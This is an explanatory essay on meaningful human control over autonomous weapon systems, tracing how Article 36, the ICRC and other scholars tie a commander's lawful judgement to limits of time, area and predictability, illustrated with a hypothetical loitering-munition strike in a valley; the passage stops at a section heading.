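# Limits of time, area and predictability as a condition of meaningful human control over weapons

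## What is meaningful human control, and why do time and area matter to it?

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of weapons. It requires people to have substantial, not merely nominal, control over each attack. The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the control of weapons. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have since used it mostly to argue about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. According to the broadcaster A News, they agreed in November 2026 to continue for another two years but did not settle whether any new rules would be legally binding.

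Suppose a commander has watched drone video of four enemy armoured vehicles standing on a road in a valley. There are no houses nearby and nobody else is on the road. She approves a strike, and her unit launches a munition that circles over the valley, compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description of an armoured vehicle, and dives on whatever matches. It might find the vehicles two minutes later, or the vehicles might move under trees and the munition find a match only after six hours.

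In the two-minute version, the commander clearly approved a strike on these four vehicles, on this road, with nobody beside them. Six hours later, the crews may have surrendered, and families from the next village may be leaving by the same road and walking between the vehicles. Her own side may have captured the vehicles, or different ones may now match the target description. She gave the same order in both versions, but in the second it works as permission to strike anything in the valley that fits the description, at any time that afternoon. If she meant to give that permission, she needed to think about the whole afternoon; if she meant to approve a strike only on what she had seen, the weapon has gone beyond her approval.

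Distance can have the same effect as delay. A munition also allowed to search the neighbouring valleys could, within the same two minutes, reach a road the commander had never looked at.

### The terms

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how an autonomous weapon system works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, light, shape, movement or radio signals. The weapon applies force when the readings fit a target profile, which is the set of readings that makes it treat something as a target. A profile might combine the infrared signature of a type of tank with the tank's speed and direction.

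A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Mines meet it, as do some loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area before they strike) and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. A drone whose operator picks every target does not meet it, nor does a missile that only steers itself towards a target a person has chosen.

Because a profile describes a class of things, the user of such a weapon, as the ICRC stresses, does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly where and when. This hardly matters in the two-minute version of the valley case, since the only things there that fit the profile are the four vehicles on the commander's screen. Her knowledge of what is in the valley lets her use a general description to strike a particular target, but only while that knowledge is still accurate.

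Five further terms describe the commander's position.

| Term | Meaning | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | What the commander believed about the target, the civilians, the surroundings and the weapon when deciding to use force | Four enemy vehicles, an empty road, a munition that recognises armour |
| Outdated assessment | An assessment that no longer matches the situation in a respect that matters to the decision | Families are now on the road |
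| Duration | The time from the human decision until the weapon can no longer apply force | Six hours or more, if the munition can stay up that long |
| Area of operation | The space within which the weapon may find and strike targets | The valley, or the valley and its neighbours |
| Context of use | The surroundings in which the weapon operates, including the people and objects present and how they change | Road, trees, village, traffic |

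Duration runs until the weapon can no longer strike, though the strike itself may come much earlier. It is the same whether the munition strikes early or late, and the commander cannot know at launch which will happen. The ICRC therefore concludes that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon could carry out, over the whole area and the whole period, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander who launches a six-hour weapon must then assess all six hours, even if it hits something in the second minute.

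The passing of time alone therefore does not make an assessment outdated. A commander may know that villagers bring their animals down the road at four o'clock, and set the munition to shut down at three. Her assessment already accounted for the animals, so their arrival does not make it outdated. An outdated assessment also differs from one that was wrong from the start, for example because the vehicles on the screen were civilian all along. Shorter time limits do little to prevent that kind of error.

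### Two meanings of predictability

People who call a weapon predictable may mean that it does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, or that its user can foresee what will happen when she releases it in a particular place. The second meaning matters most in the debate about human control, and from here on "predictability" has that meaning unless otherwise qualified.

As early as 2014, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguished the predictability of a system's actions from the predictability of their outcomes. It noted that a foreseeable action can have surprising results in a particular environment. A pressure mine behaves very consistently, exploding when something heavy enough presses on it, but whoever laid it on a road may not know whether an army lorry or a bus will come along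 first.

Article 36's *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a background paper by its managing partner Richard Moyes, took the same view. Moyes argued that predictability depends partly on the technology, but more fundamentally on how the technology interacts with its environment. On this view, engineers cannot establish predictability on a test range alone, because it also depends on where the weapon is later used. Time and area matter because they determine how much of the world the weapon can interact with.

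### What the judgement is for

The commander's assessment serves a legal purpose, because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, places three duties on people who plan or decide on an attack.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians, unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will normally remain one for hours. The status of other targets can change more quickly. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. In an ICRC example close to the valley case, a user activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, although she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles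 within the area of operation to trigger it too. The ICRC classes this as an indiscriminate attack.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm a commander expects it to cause to civilians who are not its target would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. Both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage can change. Destroying four armoured vehicles on their way to a bridge is worth a great deal to the defenders at noon, but much less once the bridge has fallen. The expected harm depends on who is likely to be near the vehicles when the warhead explodes. Because the rule concerns expected harm, a commander does not breach it merely because the attack hits a bus that nobody could have foreseen, but she could be expected to account for a bus that runs at the same hour every day.

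The third duty is to take precautions. The commander must verify the target, choose means and methods of attack that spare civilians as far as feasible, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. This duty continues after launch. Little that would justify cancelling is likely to come to light in two minutes, but a good deal may in six hours, and the commander can act on it only if somebody is still watching the valley and can stop the munition.

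All three duties fall on people. A munition that reacts to a pattern of heat carries out a process without weighing civilian harm against military advantage. As Article 36 said in 2016, the commander has to anticipate the results of that process when she judges whether the attack is lawful. If she cannot, no one else in the chain of command makes that judgement for her.

### How the phrase entered the debate

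In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. But a doctrine note issued by his ministry two years earlier described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

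Article 36 compared the two statements. It objected that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so if setting some parameters is enough for human control, the minister's promise rules out nothing. The organisation therefore asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and named three minimum requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the proposed target objects and the likely effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. The paper came out on 23 April 2013, the day Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the organisation announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

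Time and area were already part of the argument in the 2013 paper. It mentions guns on ships that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and "sensor-fuzed" munitions, which detonate when their sensors detect a suitable target. According to Article 36, the case that these weapons are lawful depends on the operator understanding what the sensors respond to and controlling how long or where the weapons function. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set limits on time or area.

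The term "human control" predates the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which UNIDIR credited to Article 36. UNIDIR found the shorter term in a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin and a 2012 directive of the United States Department of Defense. It also observed that others had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the longer phrase. Those words matter to the question of time and area. Engineers can exercise a kind of control over a weapon system by designing it well, but an attack happens at a particular time and place, and control over it has to include knowledge of both.

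Moyes set out the reasoning behind the phrase in the 2016 paper. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by the political scientist Heather Roff and Moyes for the same Geneva meeting, gives it in the same words. The first premise is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer tells her to, without clarity or awareness of what she is doing, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Together they lead to the conclusion that there must be some human control and that it must be substantive.

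The premises support limits of time and area less than they appear to. The premise about machines is a widespread opinion, stated without argument. The premise about the button concerns a person who does not understand what she is doing. The commander in the valley case understood the situation very well when she gave her approval, but she did not know what the valley would be like six hours later. The premises do not settle whether this difference matters. One could argue that it does not, because in both cases force lands on something that nobody has properly considered, or that it does, because people make binding decisions about an uncertain future all the time.

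This would not have troubled Article 36, which had always offered "meaningful human control" as a way to structure a debate, not as its conclusion. But Amoroso and Tamburrini complained in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that even supporters of the requirement had not settled what it entails, and that it was still "little more than an empty box".

### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The claim that links control to time and area comes in two forms. In the weak form, control diminishes as the duration and area of operation grow. Article 36 wrote in 2016 that, for environments of equal complexity, a greater area and a longer time of operation necessarily mean reduced control. The condition of equal complexity matters because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land. Roff and Moyes were more cautious and wrote that a wider area and a longer time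 will "likely" reduce a commander's ability to predict outcomes.

In the strong form, the approval of a strike, however careful it was, no longer counts as human control once the situation has changed in a way that matters. In the weak form, control declines gradually rather than ending at a threshold.

The two forms can give opposite answers about the same strike. Suppose that after six hours the same four vehicles are still under the trees with the same crews, and the road is still empty. Under the weak form, the commander's control has shrunk, because she could not have been sure of any of this. Under the strong form, her approval still holds, because nothing relevant has changed. Suppose instead that a school bus turns into the valley one minute after launch. Control is still high under the weak form, because little time has passed and the area is small, but under the strong form her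 approval has already lapsed.

The sources often switch between treating meaningful control as a threshold and treating it as a matter of degree, without saying so. In 2013 Article 36 described a threshold, writing that control "will cease to be meaningful" if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require timely consideration of the target and its context. The 2016 paper refers to reduced control, but a few paragraphs later it says that information degrades over time, so a long-running weapon may need some means of timely intervention to stay within the necessary human control. Roff and Moyes introduce their list of elements as things that "enhance" control, which is a matter of degree, but within the list they require a human being to start the technology while the information she is acting on is still relevant.

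Even that requirement falls short of the strong form. Read literally, it concerns the moment of launch, and in both versions of the valley case the commander launched the munition on fresh information. The requirement covers the six-hour strike only if it is extended to the moment when the weapon applies force. Amoroso and Tamburrini come closer to extending it this way when they object that the conditions that justified activating a loitering weapon may change rapidly while it is still searching.

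A government can fully accept the weak form and still release a weapon for a week if it thinks the military gain is worth the loss of control. The strong form rules out some strikes whatever the gain, but it doesn't give a time limit in hours either. Under the strong form, the limit depends on when something relevant changes, which a commander doesn't yet know when setting the limit before launch.

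## How does Article 36 tie a commander's judgement to time, area and surroundings?

Moyes's 2016 paper for Article 36 supplies the reasoning behind the claim that control shrinks as a weapon searches further and for longer. Moyes made the argument in pieces over several pages. Put in order, it runs:

1. A commander controls a weapon to the extent that she can use it to bring about what she intends and avoid what she does not.
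2. She can do this only as far as she can predict what will happen when she uses it.
3. To predict that, she needs to know what result she wants, how the weapon works, and what the context of use contains.
4. How well she can know the context of use depends on the size of the area of operation and on the duration.
5. In any given environment, therefore, a larger area or a longer duration makes the outcome less predictable and leaves her with less control.

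Moyes treats control here as a means to an end. A commander controls a munition roughly as a driver controls a car, by getting it to do what she wants without doing what she wants to avoid. Her intent includes avoiding certain harm, so a strike that destroys the four vehicles in the valley but also kills a family walking past them only partly achieves it. Predictability connects her intent to the result. If she releases a munition into a valley she knows nothing about and it hits enemy armour, she got what she wanted by luck.

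Article 36 does not ask commanders for certainty. They already accept some doubt about their weapons' effects and often have limited information about the places they strike.

A commander's knowledge of the weapon includes knowing which objects fit its target profile, even those the commander doesn't want to hit, and how it applies force. A heavy explosive warhead spreads blast and fragments over a wide radius, while an explosively formed projectile, a piece of metal that an explosive charge shapes and fires into the target, damages a much smaller area. A family some way down the road might survive the projectile but not the warhead.

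Moyes accepts that different people may hold different parts of this knowledge, but he requires the parts to come together at some point in one informed judgement. An engineer may know that the munition reacts to any large hot engine, and a liaison officer may know that villagers drive tractors along the road at dusk. Unless somebody puts the two facts together, nobody will foresee that the munition could strike a tractor.

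### Why a longer duration costs control

Moyes gives two reasons. People and objects may enter or leave the area in ways the commander could not have anticipated, or her aims may change after she starts the attack.

The families on the road are a case of unexpected movement, but a commander can also lose control through a change of intent. Suppose that three hours after launch, headquarters decides to capture the four vehicles intact. Nothing on the road has changed, and the munition will do exactly what the commander predicted, but that is no longer the result she wants. Better surveillance of the valley would not help her, because she needs a way to call the munition off or give it a new task. Roff and Moyes concluded that if the user's goal changes, control requires the system to follow the new goal and the user to be able to confirm that it does.

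So duration can reduce control without making the outcome harder to foresee. The five steps do not fully cover this case, because in them control is lost through poor knowledge of the surroundings, and a commander may know the surroundings perfectly and still change her mind.

Information also ages before launch. Moyes was discussing the moment a person decides to activate the weapon when he wrote that information about the context loses accuracy and relevance over time. If the drone video of the valley was already five hours old when the commander approved the strike, limiting the munition's flight time would not solve the problem, because even a hit two minutes later would be based on five-hour-old video.

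### Sea, land and the limits of the comparison

Article 36's conclusion about area and duration holds only "for any given environment", because a commander may understand the sea better than the land. A user may therefore have more control over a weapon that searches a hundred square kilometres of empty ocean for a warship than over one that searches one square kilometre of a town.

This caveat makes the argument more plausible but less useful to anyone who wants a numerical limit. Control depends on how well the commander understands the context of use, and area and duration are only rough guides to that. They are enough to rank a ten-minute attack against a six-hour one in the same valley, but not ten minutes over a town against six hours over the sea. Nor do they show whether a commander who doubles the area could compensate by halving the time. The paper therefore does not support a treaty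 that sets one limit in hours or kilometres for all weapons everywhere. Moyes wrote that the comparison "follows logically", but it may not always hold, even within one environment.

### A group of vehicles over an ever wider area

Moyes illustrates the difficulty with a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. He writes that using it might be reasonable if the commander knows that the group is within a reasonably bounded area and knows about that area. He then imagines the group spread over a wider and wider area, which the commander understands less and less.

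The four vehicles in the valley can serve as an example of his group. Suppose at first that they are parked nose to tail on two hundred metres of road and the commander can see all of it. She can tell who is standing near each vehicle, and weigh the harm she expects against the value of destroying that vehicle.

Suppose the same four vehicles have scattered along ten kilometres of road. The commander's drone shows her two of them, and she knows the other two are somewhere beyond a bend, where there are a few farms. She can still make a judgement about the attack, but for the two vehicles she can't see, she is relying on what such stretches of road are usually like.

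Finally, suppose the four enemy vehicles have dispersed across a district that includes a market town. The commander knows they are in the district and roughly how many people live there. Her estimate of civilian harm is now an average over places she has never looked at, so it would be the same whether a vehicle was in an empty field or outside a school.

The munition, the target profile and the number of targets stay the same. Only the area grows, so the commander knows little about a larger share of the attack. Few people would say that her legal assessment of the district is as good as her assessment of the road. As the area grows, her assessment presumably becomes unreasonable at some point, though no single extra kilometre seems to make it so.

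Moyes asks at what point a commander's understanding becomes so diluted that a legal assessment based on it is unreasonable. He does not answer, and he thinks that the law alone does not resolve the uncertainty and that his own list of the elements of control does not immediately resolve it either. He wanted states to recognise the question as fundamental and to start working out an answer together.

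### More support for less control than for lapsed approval

A commander's knowledge of a place, ability to predict what will happen there, and resulting control are all matters of degree. The argument therefore supports the weak form of the claim, that control declines as area and duration grow.

The strong form holds that approval lapses once the situation has changed in a way that matters. To support it, the argument would need another premise, that a judgement counts as control only if it still fits the situation when the weapon strikes. The five steps do not establish this premise, because they concern what a commander can foresee when she launches the weapon. What she could have foreseen does not change if a school bus unexpectedly turns into the valley a minute later.

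The vehicle example does not supply the missing premise either, since no time passes in it. The commander's assessment of the district lacked detail from the start, and would lack it even if the munition struck at once. Long delays and large areas can both result in a weapon striking something that nobody properly considered, but reassessing the same small area solves only the problem of delay.

Elsewhere in the paper, Moyes comes closer to the strong form, mainly in a separate legal argument that people must judge each attack in the circumstances at the time. That argument rests on the meaning of "attack" in IHL and does not depend on the five steps about predictability.

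### Control before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes placed the same elements of control in a longer sequence. Before a war, people design, test and buy weapons and train others to use them. During an attack, a commander uses a particular weapon in a particular place. Afterwards, someone must answer for what happened. They argued that control at each stage depends on the others.

Limits of time and area apply at all three stages. Predictability depends on where a weapon operates as well as on how it works, so Roff and Moyes want designers to supply guidance and constraints on the contexts in which people may use it. A commander can set a munition to shut down at three o'clock only if it has a timer. To choose a sensible hour, she also needs to have been taught what the munition does when traffic builds up. If it hits a bus at half past three, investigators will want to know whether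 the timer failed or she set it wrongly.

Roff and Moyes place the judgement required for the attack itself at the tactical level, the lowest of the three levels at which armed forces plan. Approving a week-long operation across a province does not give a general control over each attack within it. An approval becomes more like the general's as it covers a larger area and a longer period.

Roff and Moyes's conditions are loose in other respects. "Timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context, and it may come from "another system, process, or human". A second computer that stopped the munition when it detected a bus would seem to qualify. That might well save the passengers, but it would not update the commander's assessment, since she might never learn that the bus was there. They also listed as open questions how far a person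 can be from an act, in space or time, and still control it, and whether control has any fundamental threshold.

### Questions for weapon reviewers

By November 2017, when the new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva, Article 36 had turned these ideas into a checklist. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. Article 36's discussion paper for that meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), concerns the reviews that governments must carry out before they adopt a new weapon. The organisation shares its name with article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews.

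The paper proposes that reviewers consider whether users can confine a weapon to a small enough space and a short enough period for a commander to evaluate each strike it might make. They should also consider whether outside circumstances could change during that period in a way that would make a strike ineffective, undesirable or illegal. In the valley, a strike would be ineffective if the crews had abandoned the vehicles as wrecks, undesirable if headquarters now wanted them intact, and illegal if the crews had surrendered. If an assessment becomes outdated only when something relevant changes, these three criteria help show which changes are relevant. Reviewers should then ask what the weapon can report back to the commander, whether those reports would let her make an informed judgement about continuing, and whether she can switch it off or change its settings.

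A review takes place long before most attacks, so reviewers cannot know whether six hours will be too long for a particular attack. They can establish whether the weapon lets its user choose a shorter period and whether anyone can stop it once it has started, but the commander still has to choose the period.

Article 36 also linked the limits to the target profile. A weapon with a broad profile might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile. The organisation acknowledged that its questions do not draw a clear line between sufficient and insufficient control.

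### Target profiles and the space they leave open

Article 36's *Target profiles*, a discussion paper that Moyes published in August 2019, examines the link between profiles and limits. Moyes distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". An artillery crew fires at a place and a time because somebody believes a target is there. The user of an autonomous weapon system gives it a description of a target and lets it find the place and time, within what Moyes calls an envelope of time and space.

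By choosing coordinates, the artillery officer ties the shell to the situation she has assessed. The commander in the valley has given up that choice and can set only the envelope's limits of time and area. She comes closer to choosing where and when force will land as the envelope shrinks towards one spot and one moment, while a larger envelope makes her decision depend more on the description in the target profile.

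A profile always approximates what its designers had in mind. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general, which a commander wants to use against armoured vehicles where civilians also drive. If the weapon strikes only once, he notes, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

Suppose an area contains *m* military vehicles and *c* civilian ones, and the weapon is equally likely to come upon any of them first. Its chance of hitting a military vehicle is then *m*/(*m* + *c*). If there are four armoured vehicles and no civilian ones, the weapon is certain to hit a military vehicle. If the area also includes a farm with four civilian vehicles, the chance is one in two. If it instead includes a market with sixteen, the chance is one in five. The chance falls only because the commander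 has drawn the boundary differently, since the weapon and its profile are the same in each case.

Time has a similar effect, because a weapon that searches for longer encounters more objects. Moyes observed that as a weapon encounters more objects of different kinds, the gap between intent and performance becomes more likely to produce an unintended result. If one civilian lorry in a hundred gives readings that fit the profile, and each lorry is an independent chance of error, the risk that at least one will match is about 10 per cent after ten lorries and about 63 per cent after a hundred. The risk grows with time even if the commander's intent stays the same and the commander knows exactly how many lorries use the road each hour.

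### Rules on time, duration and location

In *Target profiles*, Moyes also proposes banning profiles that represent people, profiles where the user cannot effectively understand the conditions for applying force, and profiles that can change while the weapon is in use. Users of the remaining weapons would have to understand the system and control the time, duration and location of its use well enough to fulfil their legal obligations.

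The ban on changing profiles extends the earlier argument from changes in the valley or in the commander's plans to changes in the munition itself. If a munition can revise its own description of an armoured vehicle while it circles, her assessment can become outdated even though the road, the crews and her intentions have not changed, because the munition may now strike a different class of objects from the one she considered. Moyes would still allow forces to change profiles between uses, provided that somebody approved the new profile and the commander understood it.

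Moyes also separates the time of an operation from its duration. By duration he means the period in which the sensors search and can trigger a strike, which may be shorter than the time since the human decision. On Monday, a commander might approve an attack by a munition that waits on the ground until Thursday and then searches for ten minutes. A rule that limited only the search period would permit this. Moyes therefore proposes a separate obligation to keep that period close enough to the human judgement that the judgement is relevant to the circumstances when the attack happens.

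Article 36 moves towards the strong form here. Moyes cites with approval an ICRC statement of March 2019 that the planning assumptions behind an attack "must have continuing validity until the execution of the attack", which means they must still hold when force lands. In his own milder wording a paragraph later, people should understand and limit the operation so that they can reasonably expect their assumptions to remain valid.

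The two versions differ on the unexpected school bus. If no reasonable commander would have foreseen it, the commander satisfied Moyes's milder wording when she launched the munition, whatever happened afterwards. On a literal reading of the ICRC statement, one of her assumptions was no longer valid when the munition struck. Moyes's wording is easier for a commander to follow because she can apply it before she acts. But it accepts some strikes on situations that nobody had judged, and so loses part of the strong form's appeal.

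Moyes said that limits on space and time do not by themselves give anyone adequate information. For example, restricting an attack to ten minutes does not give a commander control over it if they have never looked at the area where it will take place.

### From discussion paper to treaty language

In a November policy note, Article 36 (2019) says that a strike's effects are subject to a "window of uncertainty" because no commander sets its exact time and place. The difference between the profile and the intended target adds a second uncertainty. Article 36 recommends obligations to keep the area small enough and the duration short enough for people to apply legal judgements to specific circumstances.

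By 2023, Article 36 wanted a treaty to prohibit systems whose area or duration users cannot sufficiently limit, as Minor (2023) told a British parliamentary inquiry on its behalf in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*. She wrote that as autonomous weapons cover larger areas and longer periods with more complex profiles, people risk making legal judgements on "more and more diluted understandings" of where, when and to what they will apply force. She also complained that existing IHL gives no guidance on the duration or area of an individual attack. Both points recall the scattered vehicles of 2016.

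Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons*, submitted to the UN Secretary-General and dated 8 May 2024, condenses the position into a few lines suitable for a treaty. Users must sufficiently understand the weapon, sufficiently evaluate the context, and sufficiently limit duration and area "in order to meaningfully apply existing legal rules". A weapon that nobody can use in this way would be unlawful. The submission says that missile defence systems such as Iron Dome would meet these requirements, because their operators can understand what triggers them and control where and for how long they function.

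These duties closely follow the 2016 argument in requiring commanders to know the weapon and the context, and to keep the context small enough to know. Eight years after Moyes asked when understanding becomes too diluted, there is still no defined point, only the undefined word "sufficiently".

When states began drafting possible treaty elements in the GGE, they included part of this. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), a briefing for the March 2025 session, welcomes the draft's limits on types of targets, duration, geographical scope and scale. It lists as a major omission the lack of a clear requirement that users adequately understand the system and its potential effects in the context of use. The objection makes sense in light of the five steps. Limits help because they keep the context small enough for a person to know, but without a duty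 to know it, a state could comply with a limit on duration by setting a timer, even if the user knew little about the context.

Article 36 has since widened its work to include software that recommends targets to people. In the 2026 statement *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to halt the use of such systems until rules are in place. They refer back to the organisation's earlier proposals on autonomous weapons and set no new limits of time or area. Such limits would do little here. If an officer approves a recommended target after a few seconds' glance and an aircraft strikes it at once, her assessment has had no time to become outdated, but she may hardly have assessed the target at all. The statement also urges states to use the review conference later that year to move to treaty negotiations. Seven countries proposed this without success, according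 to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The objection that "meaningful" is vague

Critics have complained since the early debates that "meaningful" is undefined, so nobody can apply the standard. Moyes replied in 2016 that these critics "miss the point". States could say "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" instead, but each word would be just as vague until they agreed what kind of control it required. "Meaningful" is a placeholder for that agreement. Moyes preferred it because it is general, comes more from a principle than from a desired outcome, and suggests human meaning, while other words might suggest an administrative procedure. He also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because it had not come from a state.

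The organisation repeated the reply in 2017, when it called the term a placeholder. It also argued against one alternative, "sufficient", because that word implies a minimum, whereas "meaningful" arguably brings in wider concerns about human dignity.

This is a convincing answer to critics who only want a different adjective. The states' draft of November 2024 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement", but a reader who can't tell whether six hours in the valley is meaningful control will find it no easier to tell whether it is context-appropriate. Open standards are also not unusual in this field. Proportionality, for example, depends on whether harm is "excessive", and no treaty gives a figure for that.

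The reply is weaker against someone who accepts the word "meaningful" and wants to know how to apply it. Article 36 argues for new rules partly on the grounds that states can stretch existing terms such as "attack" until the duty to make a judgement means very little. Roff and Moyes warned that a demand for legal compliance alone could become hollow in this way. A government could stretch "meaningful" just as far. It could release a weapon for a week and claim that its control was meaningful because states had not agreed otherwise.

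Moyes's best answer to the lack of a fixed limit is his argument that spelling out the elements of control should move states towards more specific legal assessments. On that view, a government that wanted to extend an operation from one hour to six would at least have to explain how its commander could still judge what the weapon might do. But the government would decide for itself whether its explanation was good enough, unless other states had agreed on some answers first.

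Article 36 has tried to get such answers from governments. The November 2019 note lists seven assertions for them to accept or reject. One is that users should control area and duration so that they can meet their legal obligations. Another is that a strike should follow the human judgement soon enough for that judgement to be relevant. Minor put all seven to the British inquiry in 2023 and noted that the organisation had already asked the government for its answers.

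## How do other scholars and organisations state the condition?

The organisation Article 36 wants a treaty to require users to limit duration and area "sufficiently", which leaves open how much is enough and whether a commander may take some other measure instead. Writers outside the organisation disagree on both points. Some ask only that the commander be well informed when she decides. Others want someone to decide again shortly before the weapon strikes.

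### An informed decision without a fixed limit

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the least demanding account in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They begin with weapons that armed forces already use. They argue that a definition of control that ruled out uncontroversial weapons would win little support from states and would probably miss whatever is new about autonomy.

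Horowitz and Scharre look at how people control force in several kinds of fighting. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by themselves while a person watches and can switch them off. Horowitz and Scharre find that in every case somebody makes an informed, conscious decision, and knows enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. These are two of the three components they consider essential to meaningful human control. The third is that the weapon's design and testing, and its operators' training, ensure effective control.

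None of the three is a limit of time or area. Such limits appear only in a short passage on controllability, where Horowitz and Scharre cite lists from UNIDIR and the United States Department of Defense. UNIDIR's list includes geographic and time limitations, along with the weapon's mobility and the operator's understanding of it. The Department's list, from its directive on autonomy in weapons, includes time constraints, along with safety devices, realistic tests and protection against tampering. Horowitz and Scharre call everything on the lists important, but as a matter of good design. They treat a timer as one of many features that help an operator use a complex weapon as she intends.

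A limit could still follow indirectly. If the commander in the valley launches a six-hour munition and knows only what the road looks like now, she may lack sufficient information about the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. She could fix this by learning more about the afternoon or by choosing a shorter flight, and the three components allow either. They also do not require her decision to fit the situation when the munition strikes. Horowitz and Scharre ask what people knew when they acted, so the arrival of a school bus that nobody could have foreseen would not mean she lacked control.

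Horowitz and Scharre are also less strict than Moyes about who must know what. Moyes wanted the different pieces of knowledge combined in one informed judgement, while Horowitz and Scharre let a pilot rely on the people who chose the target, provided that each person answers for their own part. They leave open whether control must extend to each individual attack or whether a senior officer can exercise it by setting the rules of engagement. This matters for duration because one set of rules may stay in force for months.

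Horowitz and Scharre wrote partly in reply to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts that had proposed much stricter standards to the 2014 CCW meeting. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, to be able to react to any change since planning, and to have a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre argued that even a thrown rock cannot be called back, and that people have fought without perfect, real-time awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

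Their reply is a good argument against the word "full", and they sensibly prefer Article 36's "adequate". It is a weaker argument against requiring a way to stop the attack. A catapult crew can do without a means of recall because the stone is in the air for only a few seconds and lands in a small area, roughly where they aimed it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a munition that searches a valley for six hours. Mines are a better precedent for a weapon that waits a long time and that nobody can recall, but the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines.

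### Distance between a decision and its effects

Five years later, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gave time and area a much larger role. Four researchers wrote it in their own names after a workshop in Stockholm. They argue that an autonomous weapon system puts three forms of distance between a human decision to use force and its consequences.

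Distance in time is the gap between activating the weapon and its applying force, which could be minutes or months. Distance in space is the user's uncertainty about where in the area of operation the force will land. Both contribute to what Boulanin and colleagues call "cognitive distancing", in which the user does not know what the weapon will strike, when, where or with what consequences.

Some scholars distinguish limits of time, area and predictability from physical distance. A drone pilot on another continent can still choose a particular vehicle on a screen and when to fire at it. A soldier who sends an autonomous munition over the next ridge is much closer to the target but doesn't choose which object it strikes or when.

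People can also fail to understand a weapon that operates for a short time in a small area. Some weapons might use machine-learning software whose workings nobody can fully predict or explain. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a further and "fundamentally problematic" form of cognitive distance. Because it comes from the weapon's design, a ten-minute limit would not remove it.

Their general requirement is that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of the particular weapon in the environment where it is used, which is a demand for predictability. The user must also exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack, and have effective influence over what the weapon does.

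To meet these requirements, Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three groups:

- **Limits on the weapon** restrict the types of target, the time and area of operation and the effects of the warhead. They include fail-safe mechanisms that shut the weapon down if it leaves its boundaries or malfunctions.
- **Control of the environment** keeps civilians and civilian objects away from the weapon, for example with exclusion zones at sea or fences, barriers and warnings on land.
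- **Human supervision** lets people watch the weapon at work, veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

In the valley, the commander might restrict the munition to armoured vehicles and to forty minutes. Her troops could close the road at both ends, and an officer could watch the drone video with a hand on the abort switch.

Limits of time and area formally belong to the first group, but they also help the other measures to work. Troops may be able to keep villagers off one road for forty minutes, but could hardly keep them out of a whole district for a day. An officer who can watch a screen attentively for forty minutes will probably not manage six hours. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge this overlap by listing strict limits of time and space again among the ways to keep civilians out of the area around the weapon. They also conclude that speed, duration and area all need limits because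 such weapons are difficult to supervise.

### How far one measure can replace another

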